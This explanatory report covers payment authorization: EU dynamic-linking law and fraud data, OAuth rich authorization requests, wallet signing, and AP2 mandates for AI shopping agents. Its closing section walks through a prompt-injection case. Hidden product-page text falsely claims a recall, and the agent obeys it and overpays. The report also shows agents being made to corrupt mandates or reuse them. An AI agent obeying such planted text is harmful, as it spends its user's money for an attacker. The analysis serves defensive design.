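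Suppose customers send one million payments between their own accounts without strong authentication, and one million payments to other people with it. Fraudsters succeed once in the first group and 20 times in the second, where they would have succeeded 40 times without strong authentication. Strong authentication has halved fraud in the second group, even though the fraud rate there is still 20 times higher than in the first.

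The card figures may be biased in the other direction. Card fraud rates were 17 times higher for payments where the payee's provider was outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not be compulsory, than for domestic payments. But payments outside the EEA had substantially higher fraud rates even when banks used strong authentication, so the payee's location matters too. Weaker cooperation between banks across borders may explain part of the difference.

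Even a perfect estimate of strong authentication's effect on fraud would not isolate the effect of dynamic linking. Every remote payment that must have strong authentication must also have the link, so there is no group of similar payments with only strong authentication. Payments in shops can have strong authentication without the link, but remote payments are easier to attack with stolen card details. The card fraud rate in 2024 was 0.007% in person and 0.091% remotely, and a direct comparison would wrongly attribute this 13-fold difference to dynamic linking.

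The fraud category closest to what dynamic linking prevents is a criminal modifying a customer's payment order. This made up about 1% to 2% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2024, or roughly €25 million to €50 million. The share may be small because dynamic linking works well, because criminals found easier methods, or because banks misclassified some cases. A useful test would compare customers making the same kind of payment at the same bank, some using two-factor codes that cover the amount and payee and others using codes that do not, but the law rules out the second group.

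More recent totals show that fraud is still rising, but they are not broken down by authentication. Euro-area fraud reached €1.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026), and €1.9 billion in the second half, according to its *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). In the second half, credit-transfer fraud was about 15% higher than a year earlier, while card fraud fell slightly. Belgian providers reported €369 million of fraud for 2025, up 35%, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). Credit transfers made up more than 83% of that fraud.

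### When the customer approves the fraudster

A bank can meet every requirement of Article 5 and still send a customer's money to a fraudster. Suppose a man phones the customer, says he works for her bank and warns her that criminals are about to empty her account. He tells her to move €2,000 to a "safe account", number 58820913, which is his own. She enters the transfer herself, and her bank shows her the amount and account number, which she approves. Her code is specific to these details, and they remain unchanged when the bank receives them and makes the payment.

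A stronger code would not have helped her, because the caller deceived her before she entered the order. Dynamic linking ensures that the bank executes what the customer approved, and in this scam it did. Displaying the account number could have helped only if it had made her doubt the caller's story, but he had already told her which number to expect.

In another version, the fraudster has stolen the customer's login details and starts the payment himself. He phones her and says she must approve a prompt to cancel a suspicious transaction. But the prompt shows a payment of €2,000 to a stranger, so dynamic linking gives her a chance to notice the fraud, though a persuasive caller may have an explanation ready. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* lists impersonating bank employees and exploiting legitimate authentication among the current methods of payment fraud in Europe.

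Such scams, which the EBA and ECB call "manipulation of the payer", accounted for 74% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023, while the total grew by 24%. These figures imply that losses to manipulation rose from about €1.3 billion to nearly €1.9 billion and accounted for all of the growth, since other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. This fits the idea that strong authentication led criminals to switch from stealing credentials to deceiving their owners, although better tools for deception could produce the same pattern.

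A valid code can also count against the victim afterwards. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because banks treat every payment with strong authentication as authorised by the customer, but add that nobody can assume this automatically. If a caller persuaded the victim that she was cancelling a payment, her code isn't evidence that she meant to pay.

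### Checking the payee's name

A customer usually knows the payee by name, but her bank sends the money to an account number. Dynamic linking protects the number she approved but does not tell her who holds the account. Under verification of payee, she enters the payee's name and IBAN, her bank asks the payee's bank whether they match, and she learns the answer before she approves the transfer.

The name check is most useful against false invoices. Suppose an attacker sends the customer a copy of Merchant A's invoice with his own IBAN on it. She types in that IBAN, sees it again on her phone and approves it. The numbers match, so dynamic linking does not detect the fraud. The name check shows that the account does not belong to Merchant A, which she could not have learned by comparing digits.

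The name check is less useful in the "safe account" scam. The caller can give the customer the real name of the account holder, who may be an accomplice, and say that this person is the bank's security officer. The bank then reports a match. If the names do not match, the caller can tell the customer to expect a warning and ignore it. She can normally still make the payment after a mismatch, so the result depends on how seriously she takes the warning.

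The Instant Payments Regulation requires providers to offer the check on euro transfers. Those in the euro area have had to do so since 9 October 2025, and those in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027, according to the payments news site The Paypers. The regulation also requires most providers to offer instant transfers, which leave little time to stop a fraud. In the countries with complete data, the number of fraudulent instant transfers grew by 175% over the three years to 2024, while the total number of instant transfers grew by 98%.

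The EBA and ECB's figures end in December 2024, before the check became compulsory, and they say only that it may help to contain fraud. Later euro-area totals add little. The value of fraudulent credit transfers was 19% higher than a year earlier in the first half of 2025 and about 15% higher in the second half. But the check was compulsory for only 84 days of the second half, and many other things could explain a slowdown of four percentage points. Measuring the check's effect properly would require counting how often customers saw a mismatch, how many then stopped the payment, and how many of the stopped payments were fraudulent.

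### The Payment Services Regulation

PSD2 is a directive, so each country had to write it into national law, and countries have interpreted it differently. The EU plans to replace most of it with a regulation that applies directly. The text negotiators agreed on is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (document 8221/26, 17 April 2026).

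Article 85(8) keeps dynamic linking for remote payments in almost the same words as PSD2, but does not repeat the detailed conditions about awareness, codes and changes. Article 89 requires the EBA to draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force, so the exact replacement for Article 5 does not exist yet.

Article 85(9) extends protection to shop payments in which the customer holds a phone to the terminal and the phone needs the internet to authenticate the payment. The bank must then link the payment to the amount and payee, or use harmonised security measures with the same effect. The alternative may matter because existing chip-card technology does not always cover the payee. Someone asking the EBA about contactless credit transfers noted that EMV, the common standard for chip cards, provided only for signing the amount. A code that covers only the amount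 would stay the same if somebody redirected €123.50 from Merchant A to another shop.

**Payments that the payee starts.** The regulation writes several existing practices into the law itself. A merchant can charge a customer under an earlier mandate without strong authentication if the customer plays no part in starting the payment. Strong authentication is required when the customer sets up such a mandate remotely with her bank's involvement. A similar rule applies to direct debits.

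Article 85a adds a related exception for repeated credit transfers that the customer's bank sends at the payee's request. The customer and the payee must first agree on the frequency and amount of the payments and, if the amount can vary, on the circumstances in which it does. The customer uses strong authentication once, when authorizing the bank to carry out the agreement. For example, a customer might approve monthly electricity payments that depend on the meter reading. This is closer to bounded approval than to dynamic linking, because nobody knows the later amounts when the customer approves the payments. The article does not require a maximum amount.

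Two elements of strong authentication may now both come from the customer's body, such as a fingerprint and a face scan, if the bank can show that they are independent. Banks may not require a smartphone for strong authentication unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service. Future exemptions must be based on the level of risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the channel, or whether the payer is a consumer. As under the present rules, a bank can always require strong authentication.

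The regulation deals with scams mainly outside the authentication articles. The customer's bank must check each payment for signs of fraud before sending it, and the payee's bank must do so before making the money available. If the customer's bank cannot give her evidence that both did this, it must refund her unless she acted fraudulently. Banks will also have to report how many refunds they refuse and why, which should make it easier to see how often they blame the victim.

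The Council adopted its position in late October 2026. According to Dnews' *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης* (2026), the position rests on the text already agreed with Parliament, so the authentication rules should be unchanged from April. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) summarizes the position's main protections, which include a name check for credit transfers that the existing framework does not cover and refunds for consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. The consumer must promptly report the fraud to the bank and the police. A bank that refuses a refund because the consumer was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently must prove the negligence or fraud.

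The refund would cover the customer who sent €2,000 to the "safe account" after a caller posed as her bank. According to The Paypers, it would not cover her if the caller had posed as a police officer, or if she had paid the same amount to a romance or investment fraudster. Her approval, her code and the bank's display could be identical in all four cases.

As of 5 December 2026, Parliament had provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December. Its economic affairs committee voted 45 to two to recommend approval, and Parliament can reject or amend the text only by a majority of all its members. If Parliament approves the regulation, it will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of its rules will apply 21 months after that. If it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, those rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The name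 check for all credit transfers, and the liability rules for banks that apply it incorrectly, would follow between May and July 2029.

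## OAuth Rich Authorization Requests

European payment law requires a bank to tie an approval to an amount and a payee, but it does not specify how a shopping program outside the bank should describe the payment. RFC 9396, published in 2023, supplies a format. It adds a parameter called `authorization_details` to OAuth messages. Instead of requesting a scope such as `payments`, the program sends a structured description of what it wants to do. A shortened version of the request to pay Merchant A looks like this:

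```
[ {
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "instructedAmount": { "amount": "123.50", "currency": "EUR" }
} ]
```

Every object in the list must have a `type`. Whoever runs the interface defines the type, including its other fields, their permitted values and their meaning. Lodderstedt and colleagues use `payment_initiation` only as an example, so two banks could use that name for types with different fields. For types that several organizations share, they recommend a name that can't clash with anyone else's, such as a web address the type's designer controls.

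### From the request to the payment

The payment goes through five steps:

1. The shopping program sends the object to the authorization server.
2. The server checks the object against the definition of its type. It must refuse an unknown type, an unknown field, a missing required field or an invalid value.
3. The customer logs in, and the server shows her the payment and asks for her approval.
4. If she approves, the program receives an access token and a copy of the details she approved.
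5. The program sends the payment order and the token to the payments interface, which compares the order with the approved details and pays if they match.

The strict check in step 2 matters because an unknown field could contain a limit. For example, the program might add a `latestDate` field so that the approval ends on Friday. If the server ignored the field, it would issue a token without that limit, and the mistake might go unnoticed.

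A server that predates RFC 9396 will ignore the whole `authorization_details` list, because OAuth's original rules require it to ignore any parameter it doesn't recognize. If the request also includes the `payments` scope, the program may receive a token for any payment. The program can avoid this by checking the server's published list of supported types before making the request, then checking that the server returned the approved details. RFC 9396 also recommends that each interface use either scopes or authorization details, but not both.

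Validation covers only the form of the request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) gives a machine-readable definition of a payment type that requires a currency code of three capital letters, an amount with at most two decimal places, and an account number of 15 to 34 capital letters and digits. An account number with one wrong digit passes, and so do both "123.5" and "123.50". An interface that followed only RFC 9396's rule of comparing text exactly as written would refuse an order for 123.5 under an approval for 123.50, so the type definition should require two decimal places or specify that amounts are compared as numbers.

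The payments interface can get the approved details in two ways. The authorization server can write them into the token, using a signed format called JSON Web Token (JWT), or the interface can send the token to the authorization server and request the details, which is called token introspection. A JWT avoids this extra request, but anyone who gets an unencrypted one can read the payee and the account numbers. A long list of details can also make the token too large for the message header that carries it. Zehavi recommends introspection in such cases.

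RFC 9396 leaves the comparison in step 5 to the type definition. Most of its payment examples name the payee as Merchant A, but two use "Merchant123" with the same account number. An interface that compared every field would refuse an order for Merchant A under an approval for Merchant123, but one that compared only account numbers would pay it. In a safer design, the interface takes the amount and account from the approved details and ignores the program's copy, so it cannot check one order and execute another.

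### Values that multiply into combinations

Lodderstedt and colleagues define five optional fields that designers can use in any type:

- `locations`: the servers where the program will use the permission
- `actions`: what it may do, such as read or write
- `datatypes`: the kinds of data, such as contacts or photos
- `identifier`: one particular resource
- `privileges`: a level of access, such as administrator

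If an object has several values in several of these fields, the program receives every combination. One example asks for customer data at one location, with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos". If *A*, *L* and *D* are the sets of actions, locations and data types, the object grants

*A* × *L* × *D*,

which has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 members. Suppose the program needs only to read contacts and write photos. It also receives permission to write contacts and read photos, so a bug could overwrite the customer's address book.

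The program can avoid this by sending two objects. The server grants the union of what the objects request:

({read} × {contacts}) ∪ ({write} × {photos}).

This has only the two combinations of action and data type that the program needs. A single object built from these fields cannot express only those two, because any object that lists both actions and both data types includes all four combinations.

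The multiplication rule covers the common fields, and each bank decides how its own fields combine. Suppose a bank gave a payment type lists of amounts and payees, and multiplied them the same way. A customer who wanted to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and €2,000 to her landlord would also approve a payment of €2,000 to Merchant A. The `payment_initiation` example avoids this by allowing only one amount and one payee per object.

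### Details that the server adds

A program often cannot name everything in advance. A budgeting program, for instance, may not know which accounts the customer has. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, such a program sends empty lists for accounts, balances and transactions. The customer chooses her accounts on the authorization server's page, and the server fills in the lists before it issues the token, a step called enrichment. The program ends up with access to the transactions of two accounts but the balance of only one.

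Empty lists are risky notation because another designer might use them to mean "none" or "all". Lodderstedt and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. Each type definition has to state whether the server may add details and what an empty or missing field means.

For the payment to Merchant A, the server could add the customer's chosen account and an expiry date, both of which narrow the approval. Changing the amount or the payee would create a different payment, so the server should make its additions and show the customer the result before she gives final approval.

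The program also needs to read the authorization details returned with the token, because the customer may have approved less than the program requested. The server may omit some values from this copy of the details, so the program cannot always predict which orders the interface will accept.

### No general test for "more" or "less"

An authorization server often has to decide whether an earlier approval covers a new request. For example, a program that a customer has allowed to read her accounts and transactions might request a weaker token that can only list the accounts. The server should be able to issue that token without asking her again.

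With scopes, the server can often just check that each requested label is on the approved list. RFC 9396 has no equivalent rule for authorization details and warns that simply comparing two objects is usually unreliable.

Suppose the customer has approved €123.50 to Merchant A, and the program now requests a token for €100 to the same merchant. The objects look identical whether the type defines the amount as a maximum or as an exact figure. If it is a maximum, the server can grant the request because €100 is below the approved amount. If it is exact, €100 is a different payment and needs a new approval.

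In terms of sets, the server has to check that every transaction the new request allows was already allowed:

*S*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>old</sub>.

An authorization server can work out what a request permits only from the definition of its authorization details type. Adding "write" to a list of actions expands what the request permits, while adding a payee to a request that named none restricts it to that payee. Whether "write" includes "read" also depends on the interface.

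Each type therefore needs its own comparison. For the account example, Lodderstedt and colleagues check that the earlier approval contains an object of the same type, that the object's actions include listing accounts, and that it covers every location in the new request.

### How far the standard binds a transaction

A token with authorization details can grant access to a resource rather than authorize one transaction. One example in RFC 9396, of type `financial-transaction`, requests withdrawals in US dollars from a named account. It specifies no amount, payee or limit on the number of withdrawals, so it is an access permission despite its name. Another example grants administrator privileges over a whole interface. The format can also express a bounded approval if the bank defines fields such as a maximum price and a list of merchants, and its interface enforces them.

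RFC 9396 has no standard field that limits a payment authorization to one use, so the bank has to prevent replay itself. In the payment example, the program receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the customer again. If the bank marks only the access token as used, the program can get another one for the same €123.50 and pay Merchant A twice.

Second, the bank cannot just revoke the token after the payment, because the example also lets the program check the payment's status or cancel the payment. Instead, the bank has to record that the program has used up the customer's approval to *start* a payment, and this record has to apply whichever token the program presents. The example token includes a transaction number that could identify the record, although Lodderstedt and colleagues include it for tracing.

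The server must present everything the program requests, including any scopes, but each bank decides the wording and layout. RFC 9396 does not require a trusted display, or even that the amount appear on the approval page. In Europe, the dynamic linking rules require the bank to show the amount.

The customer may learn little from an exact request. In an example about signing documents, the program sends the hash of each document and a label such as "Credit Contract". If the server doesn't have the documents, it can show only the labels, so a dishonest program could label the hash of a loan contract "Delivery receipt". The resulting token would be valid only for that contract, but the customer would have approved it blindly, as users of Estonia's ID card did.

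### Keeping the details out of the browser

In the basic OAuth flow, the program redirects the customer's browser to the authorization server with the transaction details in the web address. Malware like the browser extension Gühring described can edit them there, and the server would still receive a well-formed request.

Two OAuth extensions prevent this change:

- With a **signed request**, the program signs the request before giving it to the browser. The server refuses it if anyone has changed it.
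- With a **pushed request**, the program sends the request directly to the server, which stores it and returns a short-lived reference. The browser carries only the reference and the program's identifier.

A pushed request also keeps personal data out of web addresses, which can leak to other sites, and avoids very long addresses. A signed request is still readable unless the program also encrypts it. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that an attacker could copy even an encrypted request, open it on his own device and read the decrypted details on the server's approval page. They suggest showing only part of the data or checking, where possible, that the person who logged in is the expected user.

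*FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025), a stricter version of OAuth for banks and other sensitive services, requires the server to authenticate the program that pushes a request and to reject any request that arrives another way. The reference to a pushed request must expire in less than ten minutes. An attacker might still replace the reference with one for another payment, so the program must also create a fresh secret for each request and tie it to the browser in which the customer started the payment.

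None of this helps if the details were already wrong when the program sent them, for example because malware had changed the shopping basket. Malware can also alter the approval page in the customer's browser, so a separate trusted display is still useful.

FAPI 2.0 also protects the later steps. It requires access tokens to be sender-constrained. The authorization code, a temporary code that the program exchanges for a token, works only once and lasts at most 60 seconds. (It is unrelated to the authentication codes in payment law.) These rules make an approval hard to steal, but they don't stop the program from using its own token twice.

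The FAPI 2.0 profile requires the interface to check that a token is sufficient for each request, but does not define what makes a token sufficient for a payment. It recommends RFC 9396 only in a note, for cases where scopes are not expressive enough. A bank can therefore comply with the profile without using authorization details. The OpenID Foundation approved the final version on 22 February 2025, as Postnikov (2025) reports in *Implementer's Guide*.

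### Registering the payment first

Banks had to connect outside programs to payments before RFC 9396 existed. Britain's Open Banking standard uses a method that developers call "lodging intent":

1. The program sends the amount and Merchant A's account to the payments interface. The bank stores them as a payment awaiting approval and returns an identifier, say 58923.
2. The program sends the customer's browser to the authorization server with a signed request that contains the identifier.
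3. The server looks up payment 58923, shows it to her and records her approval.
4. The program submits the payment with its token and the identifier. The bank checks the order against the stored payment, pays and marks the approval as used.

The Berlin Group's standard, which many banks in continental Europe use, can put a payment's identifier into the scope, as in `PIS:58923`, so that the scope refers to only that payment.

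This method's strength is that the bank fixes the details on its own server and the browser carries only a number. The stored payment also has a status, where the bank can record that the program has used the approval. But each interface needs its own registration call, and the authorization server has to look up payments that another system may hold. Ordinary OAuth software needs extra code for each bank to do this.

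A pushed request with authorization details works much like registering a payment, but uses standard OAuth messages. In both cases, the program sends the details first and receives a reference to them. The pushed request's reference identifies a request for approval and expires within minutes, while a registered payment can last until the money has moved. A bank that switches to pushed requests therefore still needs a lasting record of each payment to enforce single use.

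### Signing the details with the customer's key

With RFC 9396, the main evidence of the customer's approval is the authorization server's record. Even if the token is signed, the signature is the server's, not the customer's. *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0* (Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the customer's own key can sign the transaction details.

The protocol lets a website request a digital credential, such as an identity card, from a wallet app on the user's phone. A parameter called `transaction_data` adds a transaction to the request. With one common credential format, a bank could use it like this:

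1. The bank writes the payment to Merchant A as structured data, encodes it as a string of letters and digits, and sends it to the wallet with a nonce.
2. The wallet decodes the string and asks the customer to approve the payment.
3. The wallet hashes the string and signs the hash, the nonce and the bank's identifier with the key that belongs to her credential.
4. The bank hashes its own copy of the string, compares the result and verifies the signature.

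The wallet hashes the string as received, before decoding it, so the two sides don't need a canonical encoding. Unlike Estonia's old signing program, the wallet also has the full details.

The wallet must ignore most parameters it does not recognize in this protocol. But if it ignored `transaction_data`, it would show the customer's identity card without asking her about the payment. Terbu and colleagues therefore require a wallet that does not support the parameter to reject the request. This avoids the problem of older OAuth servers that silently drop authorization details.

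How the wallet displays a payment depends on the rules for that type of transaction. The EWC Consortium, which ran a pilot for European digital identity wallets, requires the user to confirm the details with an explicit action. The wallet may translate labels, adapt number formats and replace currency codes with symbols. A German customer might see "123,50 €" where the signed string contains "123.50" and "EUR". The two differ as text but have the same meaning, as Lioy and colleagues' definition requires.

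As with Secure Payment Confirmation, the bank still has to compare the signed details with the payment it is about to make. *Validate transaction data*, from the wallet company iGrant.io's documentation, describes a function that checks the credential, the signature and only the first transaction hash in a response. A response can contain several hashes, so a bank that asked the customer to approve two payments at once would need to check the second hash separately.

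*Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets* (Chandran, Lundin and Padayatti, 2026) describes the EU's technical specification for using European Digital Identity (EUDI) wallets in strong customer authentication. The specification defines four types of transaction data: payments, payment mandates, logins and other risky actions, and account access. According to iGrant.io's summary of the paper, banks and other payment providers within the law's scope must accept the wallet by 24 December 2027 if a user asks to authenticate a payment with it.

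The two mechanisms can work together. An authorization server could receive the €123.50 request in the RFC 9396 format, have the customer's wallet sign the payment as evidence of her approval, and then give the shopping program a token that lets it submit the order.

### Finding out which approval is missing

RFC 9396 does not provide a standard way for a program to learn how a bank describes payments, so developers have to read each bank's documentation. It also has no standard error for a valid token that does not cover the requested payment. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposed solutions to both problems. The June 2026 draft applies them to the payment to Merchant A:

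1. The program tries to pay with the token it received when the customer logged in.
2. The payments interface refuses with the error `insufficient_authorization_details`. It returns a complete payment object with the amount and payee from the failed order, and adds an interaction number and a risk rating, B-71.
3. The program sends this object to the authorization server, and the customer approves the payment.
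4. The program tries again with the new token, and the interface accepts the order.

The program can pass the object along without interpreting its fields, but a dishonest program could change them. *RAR Metadata & Error Remediation*, Zehavi's slides for a standards meeting in Vienna, describes the returned data as unsigned. If the program changes the amount, the customer can see the new amount, and the interface will refuse an order that differs from what she approved. These checks don't protect the risk rating, so a program could replace B-71 with a lower rating and perhaps get the server to ask for weaker authentication. The server could prevent this by using the interaction number to fetch the rating directly from the interface.

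The OAuth working group has since taken over the proposal. The August version, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), shortens the error to `insufficient_authorization`, moves the payment object from the response body into a header, and changes the HTTP status from 403 to 401. A program written for the June version would not recognize the new response, and the format could change again before it becomes a standard.

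The August draft also helps a program reuse tokens. If an approval is reusable, the interface can return a short reference, typically a hash of the required details, and the program looks for a token it obtained earlier under the same reference. The interface must leave out the reference if the approval is for a single use, as the approval for the payment to Merchant A should be.

A matching reference shows only that two requests are the same, not that one falls within the other. In Zehavi's example, a token for recurring debits of up to $100 also covers a debit of $80, but the two amounts produce different references. The program may still try the $100 token and see whether the interface accepts it. The draft recommends that the program try a stored token once and seek new approval once before reporting an error. This limit prevents endless attempts and spares the customer repeated identical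 approval requests.

To address the documentation problem, the draft defines a web address where the authorization server publishes a machine-readable definition of each type, with explanations and examples. These definitions can contain mistakes too. The June draft includes one for HelseID, the login service of Norway's health sector, that lists a type as `helseid_authorization` but requires objects to spell it `helseid_autorization`. A server that enforced both would refuse every request, because one spelling fails the definition and the other is an unknown type. The payment definition in the same draft permits extra fields, although RFC 9396 requires the server to refuse fields that the type does not include.

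Zehavi's slides report interest in or adoption of the proposal at Raiffeisen Bank International, at HelseID and in a proposed change to the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools. The slides do not distinguish interest from adoption.

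## Payment mandates for AI agents that buy while the user is absent

OAuth and wallet requests can describe a specific payment because the amount and payee are already known. That isn't the case if a customer tells an AI agent to buy running shoes in size 43 when the price falls below €250, and then goes on holiday. When she approves the purchase, there is no cart, no final price and perhaps no chosen shop, so she can only sign a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy.

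A mandate defines a set *S* of permitted purchases. If *A* is a list of acceptable shoes and *M* a list of shops, hers might be

*S* = { *p* : item(*p*) is in *A*, quantity(*p*) = 1, merchant(*p*) is in *M*, total(*p*) < €250, date(*p*) ≤ 31 December }.

If she names one shoe, one shop, one price and one date, *S* has a single member and the mandate is an exact approval. Each item she adds to *A* or *M* gives the agent more chances to find a bargain but also more ways to buy something she doesn't want.

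### How much the agent can spend

If the mandate allows at most *m* per purchase, *n* purchases and *B* in total, the agent can spend no more than

min(*n* × *m*, *B*).

| What the customer signs | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| One pair from Merchant A for exactly €239 | €239 |
| One purchase of one pair, up to €249.99 in total | €249.99 |
| One purchase of up to four pairs, up to €249.99 per pair | €999.96 |
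| One purchase a month for a year, up to €249.99 each | €2,999.88 |
| The same, with a total budget of €600 | €600 |
| Any number of purchases, up to €249.99 each | No limit except her balance or credit limit |

In the third row, "below €250" could refer to the price of a pair or of the whole order, and the agent has to pick one when it writes the mandate.

The user's loss is usually smaller than the amount spent. If the agent pays €249.99 for shoes that are worth €120 to her, she loses €129.99. If the shop takes them back, she loses only the postage. If the shop takes the money and disappears, she loses all of it unless somebody refunds her.

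### What AP2 puts in a mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol that Google created and announced in September 2025. Its first version focused on purchases made while the user is present, and version 0.2 also specifies purchases made while the user is absent. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance are continuing to standardize the protocol.

AP2 divides the customer's approval into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds her card details, and to the merchant's payment processor. It may also go to the card network.

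Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits, and a closed mandate names one final purchase. For the shoes, the two open mandates would contain roughly this:

```
open checkout mandate
  allowed merchants:  Merchant A, Merchant B
  line items:         one of RUN-43-BLACK, RUN-43-BLUE; quantity 1
  agent's public key, expiry time

open payment mandate
  amount range:       at most 24999 cents, EUR
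  allowed payees:     Merchant A, Merchant B
  reference:          hash of the open checkout mandate
  agent's public key, expiry time
```

The maximum is inclusive, so "below €250" becomes 24,999 cents. The maximum applies to the whole payment, so if the shoes cost €245 and delivery costs €9.90, the credential provider has to refuse the payment, even if the customer was thinking only of the price of the shoes.

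AP2's built-in limits identify products by an ID, often the shop's stock number, and have no field for a shoe size. The agent therefore must find the stock numbers of suitable size 43 shoes before the customer signs. A mandate for any running shoe in size 43 would need a new type of limit, and AP2 requires merchants to treat unrecognized limits as unmet.

The mandate lists a title beside each ID, but the merchant compares only the IDs. If an agent mistakenly pairs the title "Runner, size 43" with the ID for size 34, the customer reads the title and approves it, and the merchant correctly accepts an order for size 34. Cryptocurrency wallets have the same problem with descriptions of smart contracts.

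The item check requires every product in the cart to match one requirement, so the merchant cannot add a tin of shoe polish. No product may count twice. If several requirements accept some of the same products, a simple program can refuse a valid cart. Suppose the customer wants one pair of shoes that is red or blue and another that is red, and the cart contains one red pair and one blue pair. If the program assigns the red pair to the first requirement, only the blue pair is left for the second, and the check fails. AP2 suggests a maximum-flow calculation, which also tries the other assignment.

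Developers also need to be careful with units. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for the total budget, and gives 1000.00 as an example. If an agent writes 25000 for a budget of €250 and the credential provider reads the number as euros, the agent can spend €25,000.

### Who signs, and in what order

When the customer is absent, the purchase goes like this:

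1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows them to her. She approves, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
2. The agent watches the price. When it falls to €239, the agent fills a cart at Merchant A, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this cart and signs both with its own key.
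4. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and the limits on the money, then returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. It sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to Merchant A, which checks that the cart is the one it signed and that the goods are within the limits.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandates again and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each sign a receipt.

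Hashes connect the records, so nobody can combine a mandate from one purchase with the cart from another.

| Record | Who signs it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Customer | Nothing earlier |
| Open payment mandate | Customer | The open checkout mandate |
| Checkout | Merchant | Nothing earlier |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | The checkout and the open checkout mandate |
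| Closed payment mandate | Agent | The checkout and the open payment mandate |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | The matching closed mandate |

A thief who copies an open mandate cannot use it, because it contains the agent's public key and only the agent has the matching private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. In its example, a mandate for a pair of $199 sneakers lasts an hour. An agent waiting for a price to fall may need a mandate that lasts weeks.

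When the customer is present, the agent first fills the cart, the merchant signs it, and the trusted surface shows her the final goods and price. She then signs the closed mandates herself, and no open mandates are needed. If she is absent, a merchant or credential provider can switch the purchase to this process by returning an error that brings her back to approve the final cart.

The user can sign with a key in her wallet, backed by a credential from an issuer such as her bank. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign on her behalf after obtaining her approval through its own trusted surface. The second arrangement is simpler, but the signature is then the company's statement that she approved.

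In one of AP2's examples, the agent sends the wallet two objects, one with the text for the confirmation screen (an Adult Holland Lop Rabbit for $150) and one with the mandates to sign. A manipulated agent could put $150 in the first and $1,500 in the second, a weakness that earlier trusted displays also had. The wallet therefore has to compare the two objects or build the screen from the mandates.

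### Checks that depend on the merchant and the agent

The credential provider sees a hash of the cart, not its contents. This protects the customer's privacy, but unless there is a dispute, only the merchant checks whether the goods are within the limits. The merchant profits from the sale, so a dishonest or careless one could accept an order for boots under a mandate for running shoes. The payment would go through if the amount and payee were allowed, and the mismatch would be found only if somebody later compared the two mandates.

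Reuse of an open mandate is harder to prevent. A manipulated agent could send valid closed mandates to two merchants at the same moment, each for €249, and each merchant would see one correct order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent from using an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But AP2 also treats every agent as a potential attacker, and it suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing it, so that the language model cannot sign a second one.

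The credential provider and the payment network may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. A customer who allows either of two cards from different providers is more exposed to a double charge, because each provider sees only the €249 charged to its own card. For single purchases, it would be safer to require providers to refuse reuse of a mandate and to allow only one card per mandate.

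Limits on repeated purchases also depend on memory. AP2 lets the customer set a frequency, a maximum number of purchases and a total budget, and somebody has to keep the running total. The maximum number is optional, so an "on demand" mandate with neither a maximum nor a budget corresponds to the last row of the spending table.

### A poor purchase within the limits

AP2's threat model assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text the agent reads causes it to follow someone other than its user. AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage.

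Suppose the customer's list contains two pairs of shoes she would accept, one for €179 and one for €249. She expects the agent to buy the cheaper pair unless the other is clearly better. The seller of the €249 pair adds text to its product page, perhaps invisible to people, stating that the €179 model has been recalled and that shopping agents must choose the alternative. The agent acts on this text and orders the €249 pair.

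Every check succeeds, even though the customer has paid €70 more than she needed to. The stock number is on the list, the merchant is allowed, the total is below €250, and all the signatures are genuine. The merchant's signature on the checkout shows that it offered those shoes at that price, but not that the statement about the recall was true.

A €70 loss is modest for one customer, and the limit did stop the attacker from taking €2,000. But the limit applies to each mandate separately, so one attacker can exploit many of them. If the page reaches 10,000 agents and 5% of them obey it, the seller gains 500 orders and the customers overpay by €35,000 in total. Each customer may think the agent just made an odd choice.

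An attacker can also manipulate the agent before the customer signs. Since the agent drafts the mandate, a poisoned web page can cause it to add a worthless shoe to *A* or a fraudulent shop to *M*. The trusted surface then accurately shows her the corrupted list. She could notice, but people often approve harmful requests even when the prompt gives the exact details, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

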